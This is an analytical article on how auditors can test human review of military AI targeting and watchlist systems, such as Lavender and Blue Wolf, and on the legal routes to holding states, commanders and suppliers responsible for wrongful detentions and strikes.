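Article 50 of Additional Protocol I gives some guidance on the unresolved cases by requiring an army to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The rule concerns decisions to attack, not statistics, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers it. But an army has to overcome that doubt for each person it attacks, so it shouldn't count attacks on people in the unresolved group as successes merely because nobody proved they were civilians.

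Two analysts can also disagree about the same file. To measure how often they do, an auditor could ask them to judge the sample separately, without seeing the scores. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly everyone receives the same label. If each analyst labels 90% of people as members, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement in 84% of cases would then be barely better than chance, covering only about a ninth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The definition of "member" may be too vague to apply, in which case accuracy figures based on it mean little.

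Later events do not reliably settle the question either. If an army records every man killed in a strike as a militant, its targeting will look accurate whether or not the men were militants. One of Abraham's sources, whom Andersin quotes, said that "there was no supervising mechanism in place to detect the mistake", but the army denies ignoring the results of its strikes. In the West Bank, where soldiers often arrest the people they suspect, interrogation may reveal an error, but neither release without charge nor a confession under pressure proves whether someone was a fighter.

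Outside investigators can collect evidence that the software never used, including hospital rosters, employers' records, relatives' accounts and armed groups' death notices for their members. Each source has its own bias. Families may deny membership to protect themselves, and a group may claim a dead man who never fought for it. Evidence is most convincing when sources with opposite motives agree, as when both a man's family and the armed group identify him as a fighter, or when the army's file and his hospital's payroll both show that he was a paramedic.

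## Testing human review of the system's output

States usually answer figures like these by saying that a human decides. This is fair in principle, because a flag harms nobody until someone acts on it, and a careful reviewer could catch many of the software's mistakes. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* makes this argument for Israel, where only a commander may take the final decision to use force. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, among the technical challenges. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) questions the assumption that such software only assists its users. Auditors don't have to take a side in advance, because they can test how much a reviewer adds.

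### What the law requires of the reviewer

No treaty requires a human to check each output of a computer or specifies how long a check must last, but the legal duties fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty is also customary law, so it binds Israel. For surveillance and checkpoints, the Human Rights Committee expects a separate decision on each interference with privacy.

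A reviewer therefore has to assess the evidence about the individual, not just confirm that the name is on the list. The Israeli army's own rules require this. The IDF says analysts must independently examine the "basis and validity" of a suggestion from Habsora.

The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, must have trained on cases known to be wrong, and must not have their careers harmed for overriding when their managers count output. They also need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Shereshevsky (2026) adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. A commander who may refuse only unlawful targets therefore has less freedom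 than the law allows.

Finally, the reviewer should record reasons that somebody else can check, such as "Compared card by hand, photograph shows a different woman," rather than just "approved."

The Israeli army's procedure involves an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. An auditor should test each of them separately, because the evidence may go unchecked if each assumes that one of the others checked it.

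### Time per decision

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, and it limits what a reviewer can have done. The auditor first times a trained analyst doing the check properly. Suppose reading the file, listening to two intercepted calls and comparing photographs takes 12 minutes. If, according to the log, reviewers approved 80% of flags in under a minute, they skipped most of those steps for those flags. Long review times are much weaker evidence of a proper check, because a file can sit open while the analyst does something else.

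The best-known figure is the 20 seconds that one of Abraham's sources said he spent on each person Lavender had marked. For all 37,000 people, the total would be:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Ten officers working ten hours a day could finish in about two days, so such a check involves little work. But the army may not have reviewed the whole list this way. The officer was describing his own practice, the reports concern junior militants at one stage of the war, and other staff may have reviewed the same files before or after him.

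Other accounts give longer times. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite it in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they conclude that early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. But the Post also quotes a source who said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Its reporting suggests that practice varied, which is a reason to ask for the log rather than an average review time.

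Writing for the Lieber Institute, Andersin argues that a superficial 20-second check can never satisfy the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, even if officers made it only occasionally. That seems right if nobody else examined the file, but a final 20-second look would do no harm if an analyst had already spent two hours on it.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much review was feasible. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If each had worked 12 hours a day only on reviewing the 37,000 people, they could have spent an hour on each person in a little over ten days. They also had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Still, if the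 other work took up half the soldiers' time, an hour for each person would have taken about three weeks.

### The share of recommendations rejected

An auditor cannot interpret a rejection rate without knowing how often the system is wrong. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 2% of the names, they have removed at most a fifth of the errors. At the invented checkpoint outside Mara's town, more than 96% of alerts at the lower threshold are false. Even a soldier who rejects half the alerts there stops at least 46 people by mistake for every 100 alerts.

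Figures from other settings give only a rough comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, reports a trial in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people frequently overrode them. Judges have the time and the standing to disagree. An approval rate of 99% among intelligence analysts would therefore need an explanation, which could be that the system is excellent.

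The auditor should plot the reviewers' rejection rate over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. Soldiers could instead drift towards accepting more of the system's output. If rejections fall from 12% to 2% over six months while the system's error rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably stopped checking the output.

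### Whether the reviewer saw the evidence

A reviewer who sees only a name and a score can't assess the person. According to the Post, Israeli analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. A log of those clicks would show how often they did. If analysts opened the evidence for 150 of 1,000 approvals, the other 850 rested on the score alone, unless the analysts had found the same information elsewhere.

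Senior commanders were less able to check the system's output. A former official told the Post that their reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's, and that "everything was treated as the same". A commander who doesn't know that software produced a recommendation has no reason to ask about its error rate. His approval may still be a real judgement about civilian harm, but an auditor shouldn't count it as a check on the software.

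It also matters whether analysts consult evidence beyond what produced the suggestion. The army's rules require them to look at the sources behind a Habsora suggestion, and at other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who only rereads the intercepted messages behind a suggestion may catch a bad translation, but won't discover that the telephone now belongs to the suspect's brother.

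Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm each Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. The auditor should count the independent sources in each file and sort the files by date. A drop from two to one on a particular day would point to an order, which the auditor can then request.

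### Decisions made without the recommendation

An auditor can test how much the software influences reviewers by having some of them work without it. Suppose the auditors pick 400 closed files at random. One team of analysts reviews 200 of them with the system's score showing, and a similar team reviews the other 200 with the score hidden. The first team approves 90% and the second 60%. The 30-point gap is the effect of showing the score. It doesn't show which team was right, so the auditors should include files where outside evidence has since settled the answer.

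A second design compares each person's decision on a case before and after they see the system's answer, so every change of mind is visible. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had each participant decide alone whether two photographs showed the same person, then showed them a face recognition system's answer and asked for a final decision. An army could use this order of steps permanently at a checkpoint, though it would slow the queue a little because the soldier has to decide first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses showing the machine's answer only after the human has decided, or only on request.

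Neither design detects what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine about defence, distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one from a commander whose software never displayed the alternatives. The second commander may review everything on the screen carefully and still miss them. Auditors could test for this by giving a separate team the raw intelligence and comparing its list of targets with the software's.

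### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, auditors insert flags that they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Because the auditors choose the cases, they avoid much of the difficulty of establishing who belongs to an armed group. For example, they might take a paramedic whom the hospital's payroll and the army's own file both identify as a civilian, and give him a score of 0.87.

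The test must not put anyone in danger. For targeting software, the auditors should use a copy that has no connection to the units that arrest or attack people. The reviewers may guess that it is an exercise and take more care than usual, so they probably perform better in the test than in their everyday work.

If the auditors plant 50 flags they know to be wrong and the reviewers reject 5, the reviewers have caught about one error in ten. With only 50 cases, the true share they catch could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, but even at 22% they would miss nearly four errors in five.

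The auditors also need to plant flags that they know to be right, because reviewers who reject one flag in ten at random will reject about 5 of the 50 planted wrong ones. The table shows what three possible test results would mean for a list of 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-wrong flags rejected, out of 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Known-right flags rejected, out of 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
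| Flags left on the list after review | 990 | 900 | 830 |
| Wrong flags among them | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Share still wrong | 9.1% | 10% | 2.4% |

Team B has shortened the list by 100 names without improving it. An army could truthfully report that its reviewers reject 10% of recommendations even if their review were worthless.

The kinds of error matter as much as the number. The auditors should copy mistakes that witnesses have described, such as a telephone that changed hands, a civil defence worker recorded as a fighter, or a man still listed as a member two years after he left the group. They should also plant a few obvious errors. If 5 of the 50 planted flags are for women and the reviewers reject only those 5, they are probably checking only the target's sex.

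### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have run versions of these tests, with widely differing results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to remember whether briefly shown images had contained enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The task was deliberately confusing, the participants never learned whether they had been right, and the researchers say it was not meant to model real military procedures. The experiment shows how people rely on a machine when they have almost no other information.

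In an online test, Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants knew that the simulated system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy, most at the shortest times, but they were still less accurate on average than the system alone. Wrong advice made them less accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which people missed the software's errors and overturned its correct answers. A human check at a turnstile can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them.

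Military personnel seem less likely than civilians to follow an AI's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues had 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. An auditor who tests reviewers with planted errors should compare the results with this second pair of rates.

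The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to accept as a sign of widespread distrust of the machine. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so their 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right. The researchers caution that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

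The largest military study is also the closest to the systems in dispute. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

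This is evidence against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to machines. But the experiments compared trust in software with trust in human officers, which is different from measuring whether soldiers catch errors. A soldier could approve fewer of the strikes a machine recommends and still approve the wrong ones. The participants were also in a study, with no commander waiting for the next target.

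Experiments on automation bias disagree, and the choice of participants seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Simulations described by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. An auditor therefore has to test the people who actually review the system's output, rather than assume blind trust or healthy scepticism.

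### How organisations undermine review

Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors that come from an operator's psychology from those that come from an army's procedures. If procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault. This distinction may reconcile the experiments with the accounts from Gaza. If the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists unexamined, as Abraham reported, those who approved names in seconds were following a policy, and training them to be sceptical would have changed very little.

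Quotas have a similar effect. One of the +972 sources, quoted in The Conversation, said that officers faced constant pressure to "bring us more targets". The volume of recommendations can act as a quota even if nobody sets one. According to the Post, Israel's former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. An auditor should ask for the number of reviewers on each shift, any daily target and the criteria for promotion. If reviewers reject 12% of flags on ordinary days and 3% on days when a commander has demanded more names, the demand is the most likely cause.

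The effort needed to overrule the system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Suppose a soldier at Mara's turnstile can confirm a refusal with one key, but has to telephone the district office and fill in a form to let her through. The army has then made it easier to agree with the system than to overrule it, whatever its written rules say. Auditors can time both actions to measure the difference.

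Some systems store only the approval, with a name, a date and an officer's number. They keep no rejected recommendations, no record of what the officer opened and no reason. Auditors therefore can't calculate a rejection rate or tell a reviewer who approved everything from one who refused half. They can still draw 100 approvals at random and ask an analyst who wasn't involved to reconstruct the case for each from the evidence in the file. If the analyst can do this for 90, the missing reasons are mostly a clerical failure. If only 30 files contain enough evidence, the other 70 approvals have no visible basis. The Covenant requires the state to justify each interference, so that is enough to record a breach. Under Article 57 the auditors should record "undetermined" for those 70, unless other evidence shows that the officers never looked at the files.

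## Using audit findings to establish responsibility

Even when an auditor can prove that a human check failed, someone must take the finding to a court, prosecutor, regulator or company before it can lead to compensation or a trial. They will ask for different proof.

In a hypothetical audit in March, army staff check a random 200 of the 5,000 names on the watchlist at Mara's checkpoint and find no valid reason for listing 60 of them. Of those 60, 58 come from a batch of 1,600 names that a contractor copied from telephone records. The sample contained 64 names from the batch, so about nine in ten of the batch have no valid reason to be listed. The batch included anyone who had spoken to a wanted man's relatives, and Mara is in it because patients' families ring her.

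On 14 March the brigade commander reads the staff's report and orders in writing that the list stay in use until a better one is ready, which takes nine months. In that time soldiers acting on its alerts detain 240 people, including Mara, usually for a night or two. Auditors obtain the report, the order and the detention records, and establish that the army had no evidence against 70 of the 240 apart from the batch.

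### The occupying state

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for whatever its organs do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. Soldiers detained Mara, so her detention counts as an act of the state, even though they were following what was on a screen.

The contractor's conduct is harder to attribute to the state. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable* (Kajander, Zwanenburg and Myshina, 2026) describes a meeting of about 50 specialists in Tallinn, where participants saw an accountability gap because companies now design and maintain many military identification systems, often beyond direct government or judicial oversight.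 That gap hardly affects this finding, since the army adopted the list and acted on it. It would matter if the contractor had lost the data or run the turnstile itself.

State responsibility does not generally require proof that anyone meant harm. The auditor has to show that the detentions breached a duty, such as one under Article 27 or 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and that the state's agents carried them out. The commander's order still helps, because it defeats a defence of honest mistake.

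Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 requires a state that violates the Hague Regulations to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes the state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. The ICJ treated that responsibility as customary law when it ruled against Uganda in 2005, so the rule extends to Israel. The article does not specify who may claim compensation. The Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven argued from the 1907 conference records that the drafters meant individuals to be able to claim, but German and Japanese courts have rejected individuals' claims.

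Mara's government would then need a court. The ICJ decides disputes between states only if both have consented. Israel withdrew its general consent in 1985, and Russia has never given it. The Geneva Conventions do not give the Court jurisdiction, but the Genocide Convention does, and South Africa is relying on it in its case against Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ ruling on Myanmar genocide raises new legal challenges for Israel* argues that the judges' broader standards for proving genocidal acts in the Myanmar case could complicate Israel's defence. The Genocide Convention would not help Mara, because a bad watchlist is not evidence of genocide.

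Where the ICJ has jurisdiction, it can be slow. Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and won 325 million dollars in 2022. Advisory opinions don't need the consent of the states involved, and the 2024 opinion found that Israel owes reparation, but no one can enforce that finding. After the 2004 opinion on the separation barrier, the UN General Assembly set up a register of damage. The register has collected tens of thousands of claims but has no power to pay them.

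Ukraine's prospects for compensation are somewhat better. The Council of Europe set up a register of damage in 2023, and in December 2025 states signed a convention to create a claims commission, though Russia has not agreed to fund its awards. An auditor should record each detainee's lost wages, medical costs and nights in custody now, since a claims body might not ask for them for twenty years.

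### The commander and the soldiers

Criminal responsibility requires proof that particular people committed a listed crime with a guilty mind. Many audit findings would not meet this standard. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not list excessive data collection or collective penalties as crimes, although the Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted people of imposing collective penalties.

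Unlawful confinement of a protected person is a grave breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which requires every party to prosecute suspects or hand them over for trial. In the *Čelebići* case of 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that confining a civilian is unlawful if there are no reasonable grounds to think the person is a security threat, or if the detaining side denies the required review.

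Auditors should break errors down by source, because reporting only the overall error rate would give the commander a defence. The commander could argue that the list was 70% right, and that a 70% chance is reasonable grounds for a night's detention. That might persuade a court if the errors were spread evenly, but the report traced nearly all of them to a batch of 1,600 names. Someone from that batch had only about a one in ten chance of belonging on the list, and a clerk could have deleted the batch in an afternoon.

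Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge of a consequence means awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. The commander could be virtually certain that soldiers would detain people who did not belong on the list, but not that Mara was one of them. It is debatable whether knowledge about a group is enough.

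The standard would matter even more if the army used the list to choose targets. The Yugoslav tribunal held in *Galić* (2003) that recklessness can be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Under the ICC's stricter reading, a prosecutor would struggle to convict a commander who ordered a strike knowing only that three names in ten were wrong.

A charge of command responsibility could fail because it requires that subordinates committed a crime. Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Soldiers who trusted the list made an honest mistake of fact, so they probably committed no crime.

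A prosecutor would probably do better to charge the commander directly, because Article 25 covers committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander controlled the detentions, and the written order is the best evidence of that. Without that order, the auditors would need to find out who received the report and on what day, and who could have switched off the list.

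### The International Criminal Court in late 2026

The ICC can try crimes committed on its members' territory regardless of the suspect's nationality. Palestine joined in 2015 and Ukraine in 2025, after accepting the Court's jurisdiction by declaration. Israel and Russia are not members.

The Court has announced six warrants for Russian officials, the Ukrainian news site h.ua reported in November 2026. Two of them, for President Putin and the children's commissioner Maria Lvova-Belova, concern the deportation of children from occupied areas. The other four concern missile strikes on Ukraine's energy system. No announced charge covers filtration. Russia's prosecutor general says the cases are unlawful and lack any evidence, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

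The ICC issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant on 21 November 2024. The Israeli Russian-language site IsraelInfo summarises the allegations as starvation as a method of warfare, murder, persecution and other inhumane acts between 8 October 2023 and 20 May 2024. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible for two attacks on civilians that they could have prevented. Of the announced allegations, this one is the most similar to the watchlist case, because it concerns people who did not use their power to prevent attacks. The warrants are secret, as the ICC notes in its 2025 annual report, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the evidence concerns targeting software.

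Israel (2024) disputes the Court's jurisdiction, arguing that Palestine is not a state and that, even if a non-sovereign entity could accept jurisdiction, the judges would have to examine what powers it actually has. Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser of Tel Aviv University argue that the Palestinian government that accepted jurisdiction exercised no authority in Gaza in January 2015 (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC*, 2026).

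In April 2025 the ICC's appeal judges found that the lower chamber had wrongly dismissed Israel's challenge as premature and sent it back for a new ruling, according to the United Nations. That July the lower chamber kept the warrants in force while it considered the challenge, and The New Arab's *ICC judges reject Israel's request to withdraw Netanyahu arrest warrant* reported that there was no timetable for a ruling. Israel lost a separate appeal in December 2025, when a majority rejected its claim that the prosecutor had to notify it again after 7 October 2023, according to the American Society of International Law.

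The next stage would be for judges to confirm the charges. In August, Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026) criticised the prosecutor's office for showing no sign in 21 months of seeking a confirmation hearing. It argued that such a hearing is probably the only way to rebut claims that the warrants lack evidence. The hearing matters to an auditor because it is the first time judges test the prosecution's evidence against a defence.

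The Court has no chief prosecutor. Its member states removed Karim Khan in July over allegations of sexual misconduct (Eichner, 2026, *ICC removes prosecutor who sought Netanyahu arrest warrant*) and plan to elect a successor in December 2027 (ICC, *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*).

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the Court as an institution. Sukhov (2026), in *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*, explains that the United States may punish companies that do business with the Court after a six-month grace period. The Court's president, Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, said that nine of its eighteen judges were under sanctions and that the United States had also targeted civil society groups that cooperate with the Court. Anderson (2026), in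 *US sanctions*, describes the Court as in "survival mode".

The sanctions affect who can safely give the Court an audit. In November a US judge ruled that they violate the First Amendment and protected all Americans from them, where earlier rulings had covered only the people who sued (Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*). But ICC judges lost their own attempt to block the sanctions (Russak-Hoffman (2026), in *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*). An American auditor can probably hand over the watchlist report, but a Palestinian group cannot count on the same protection and should check whether its bank or cloud provider would drop it for dealing with the Court.

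The audit would be unusual evidence even for a fully working Court. Rogier Bartels, who works there, told the Tallinn conference that the Court mostly tries senior people who were far from the crime scene and relies on witnesses, documents and experts. Its rules contain no specific provisions on biometric data. Such a court could easily use the commander's order, but it would need an expert to explain how the auditors obtained a spreadsheet of match scores and why nobody could have altered it.

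### Investigations and petitions inside the occupying state

Israel argues that outside courts are unnecessary. A ministry statement in Ynet's *ICC rejects Israel appeal, arrest warrants for Netanyahu, Gallant remain in force* calls the country a democracy with "an independent and robust judicial system". Palestinians in the West Bank can petition Israel's High Court, which few occupying powers have allowed. The court has ruled against the army over the separation barrier, assigned residence and Route 443. The army also has its own prosecutors, and it dismissed two officers within days of the April 2024 strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers.

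The ICC's rules give Israel a reason to use this system. According to Opinio Juris' *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel's Appeals* (2025), Israel could stop the cases against Netanyahu and Gallant by genuinely investigating both men for substantially the same conduct. This principle is called complementarity, and Just Security regards the Court's reading of it as narrow. Under that reading, a general inquiry into how the army uses watchlists would not block a case against Mara's commander, but a genuine criminal investigation of the commander over the batch would.

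No published Israeli High Court judgment or military investigation appears to have assessed Blue Wolf, Red Wolf or Lavender. The court has ruled on mass surveillance of Israelis, holding in 2020 that the security service could not keep tracking the phones of coronavirus patients without legislation. A Palestinian petitioner could cite that reasoning, but the army would probably respond with secret evidence, which the judges may read without showing it to the petitioner.

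An investigation may find no crime when an attack was based on bad information, as Israel's inquiry into the 2002 killing of the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh shows. The bomb killed Shehadeh and more than a dozen other people, many of them children. In 2011, a state commission reported that the harm was disproportionate, but it blamed faulty intelligence and found no grounds to suspect anyone of a crime. That finding depended on the planners not knowing who was in the buildings. The watchlist commander did know, so the date on the staff's report is important.

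Military investigators also tend to take incidents one at a time. They could investigate 70 detentions, find 70 soldiers who acted on what the screen showed, and close every file without asking who kept the batch. The Military Advocate General, who decides on prosecutions, also advises the army on its policies, so the same office may have approved the list. The Israeli rights group Yesh Din has calculated that fewer than one in a hundred complaints about soldiers harming Palestinians between 2017 and 2021 led to an indictment. Some complaints are surely unfounded, but the rate is low enough that the army should have to explain it. Israel's argument is therefore stronger for written orders, which its High Court has sometimes struck down, than for software settings, which its courts have hardly examined.

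Residents of Russian-held Ukraine have even less chance of redress from the occupier. A 2023 Russian law removes criminal liability for acts committed before 30 September 2022 in the regions Russia annexed that year, if the acts served Russia's interests.

Other countries' courts may try grave breaches. At the Tallinn conference, Karolina Aksamitowska described European war crimes trials, many arising from Syria, in which face and voice comparison helped to convict people. But she warned that biometric data gathered abroad is not always admissible under Ukrainian law. An auditor who wants to help a Ukrainian prosecutor should ask about the rules for collecting such data before photographing anyone.

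### The companies that supplied the system

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to repair it. A company whose services are only linked to the harm should use its influence over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

The contractor that compiled the batch contributed to Mara's detention. The cloud company that stores the list is probably only linked to it, unless its engineers read a support ticket about the bad names and then helped the army search them faster. The Principles are not binding, so the finding gives Mara no legal claim, though investors and journalists can use it as a standard to cite.

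Criminal charges against executives face the further difficulty of proving purpose. MTLR's *The Legal Implications of AI-Enabled Surveillance and Military Operations in Palestine*, an article by a student editor, suggests that the ICC could pursue them. But Article 25 requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a supplier can argue that its purpose was to make money. French judges have gone further than most, and in 2021 placed executives of Amesys and Nexa under formal investigation for complicity in torture over surveillance systems sold to Libya and Egypt. The MTLR article also mentions the US Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. The Supreme Court has ruled that claimants cannot use it against foreign companies and must tie an American company's wrongdoing to specific conduct in the United States.

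Data protection law may be more promising, because a regulator does not have to prove a war crime. The Irish complaint about Microsoft relies on it, though no ruling appears to be public. The best precedent concerns Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from photographs on the internet. A British tribunal cancelled the company's fine in 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning, so a private company cannot escape British data protection law merely by serving a foreign state. Collecting any fine may still be difficult, because Clearview denies that European regulators have authority over it.

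No court or regulator appears to have ruled against a supplier over software used in either occupation. The clearest result so far is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some of the Israeli defence ministry's services. Employees had protested for months, and the company dismissed several of them. Microsoft did not act until seven weeks after the Guardian published precise details, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than the protests, though the protests may have made the company more willing to act. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus and kept the contract.

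Buyers could use contracts to give suppliers duties that a court would enforce. Rok Bizjak, a legal adviser to Slovenia's defence ministry, proposed at Tallinn that military contracts require compliance with human rights law and openness about algorithm design, data handling and subcontractors. If such a clause had covered Mara's watchlist, the army could have sued the contractor over the batch, but it would have had little reason to, because the contractor had delivered what the army asked for. Giving an outside auditor the right to publish its findings would probably protect residents better.

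### Why AI laws do not cover the watchlist

The testing, logging and human checks that AI legislation requires should help establish responsibility, but the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For the biometric identification systems it does cover, the Act's rules include having two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border agencies. A company could sell the same face matcher to a European police force under these rules and to an occupying army without them.

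Other laws contain similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Israel has signed, does not cover national defence. Israel's privacy law protects security agencies from liability for intrusions they reasonably commit in the course of their duties. According to Kajander and colleagues, defence lies largely outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Nigerian law requires no independent review before soldiers search biometric databases. But the Dutch defence ministry has chosen to apply similar principles to itself, including impact assessments and independent oversight. This is some evidence that armies can work under such rules, though the Dutch are not running an occupation.

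In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution is not binding and provides for no inspectors. Separate talks on autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets without further human action, so they would probably not cover a watchlist, where a soldier makes the arrest.

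These exemptions remove the requirement to keep records that would show whether an army met its duties under the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions, though the duties themselves still apply. A European police force would have to keep the logs that Mara's auditors need, but the army near her town keeps them only if it wants to.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what learning machines do. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article, arguing that people cannot answer for a machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a programmer who warned of the risks has not done wrong, a commander cannot answer for what a machine decides for itself, and nobody can punish the machine.

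This argument best fits weapons that choose their own targets. In the watchlist case, people made the important choices, and most real systems in this field give advice that a person then accepts. Marten Zwanenburg took a similar view of biometrics at Tallinn, saying that AI mostly amplifies existing problems. Still, the argument may apply to some errors, and an auditor can count them. Suppose the auditors trace all 100 of the year's wrongful detentions at Mara's checkpoint, including those before the staff's report.

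| What the file shows | Detentions | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Name from the batch, detained after the commander read the report | 70 | The commander |
| Name from the batch, detained before the report | 15 | Whoever accepted the batch without checking it |
| Software confused two faces after proper testing and a careful check by a soldier | 3 | Probably no individual |
| No record of why the army detained the person | 12 | Nobody the auditors can yet name |

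Only three of the 100 cases are the kind Matthias described. The state may still owe those three people compensation, because its responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof similarly argued that states should pay for the serious harm autonomous weapons do, even when nobody has committed a crime.

The 12 unrecorded cases may look the same, since the auditors cannot name anyone, but somebody did decide to detain those people, and somebody else set up a system that kept no record of the reason. If an officer switched off the logs in February to save storage, the auditors can identify that officer as responsible for the missing records, even if they never learn who arrested the 12.

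A harder problem arises when responsibility is divided among so many people that no one deserves a serious penalty. The contractor copied the records, a clerk loaded them, a lawyer approved the list's purpose, and soldiers carried out the arrests. Armies had this problem long before they used software. Here, the staff's report solved much of it by giving the facts to one person who could have stopped the list. Where an army runs no such checks, auditors should send their own findings to a named officer and keep proof of delivery, so that the officer cannot claim ignorance from that date on.
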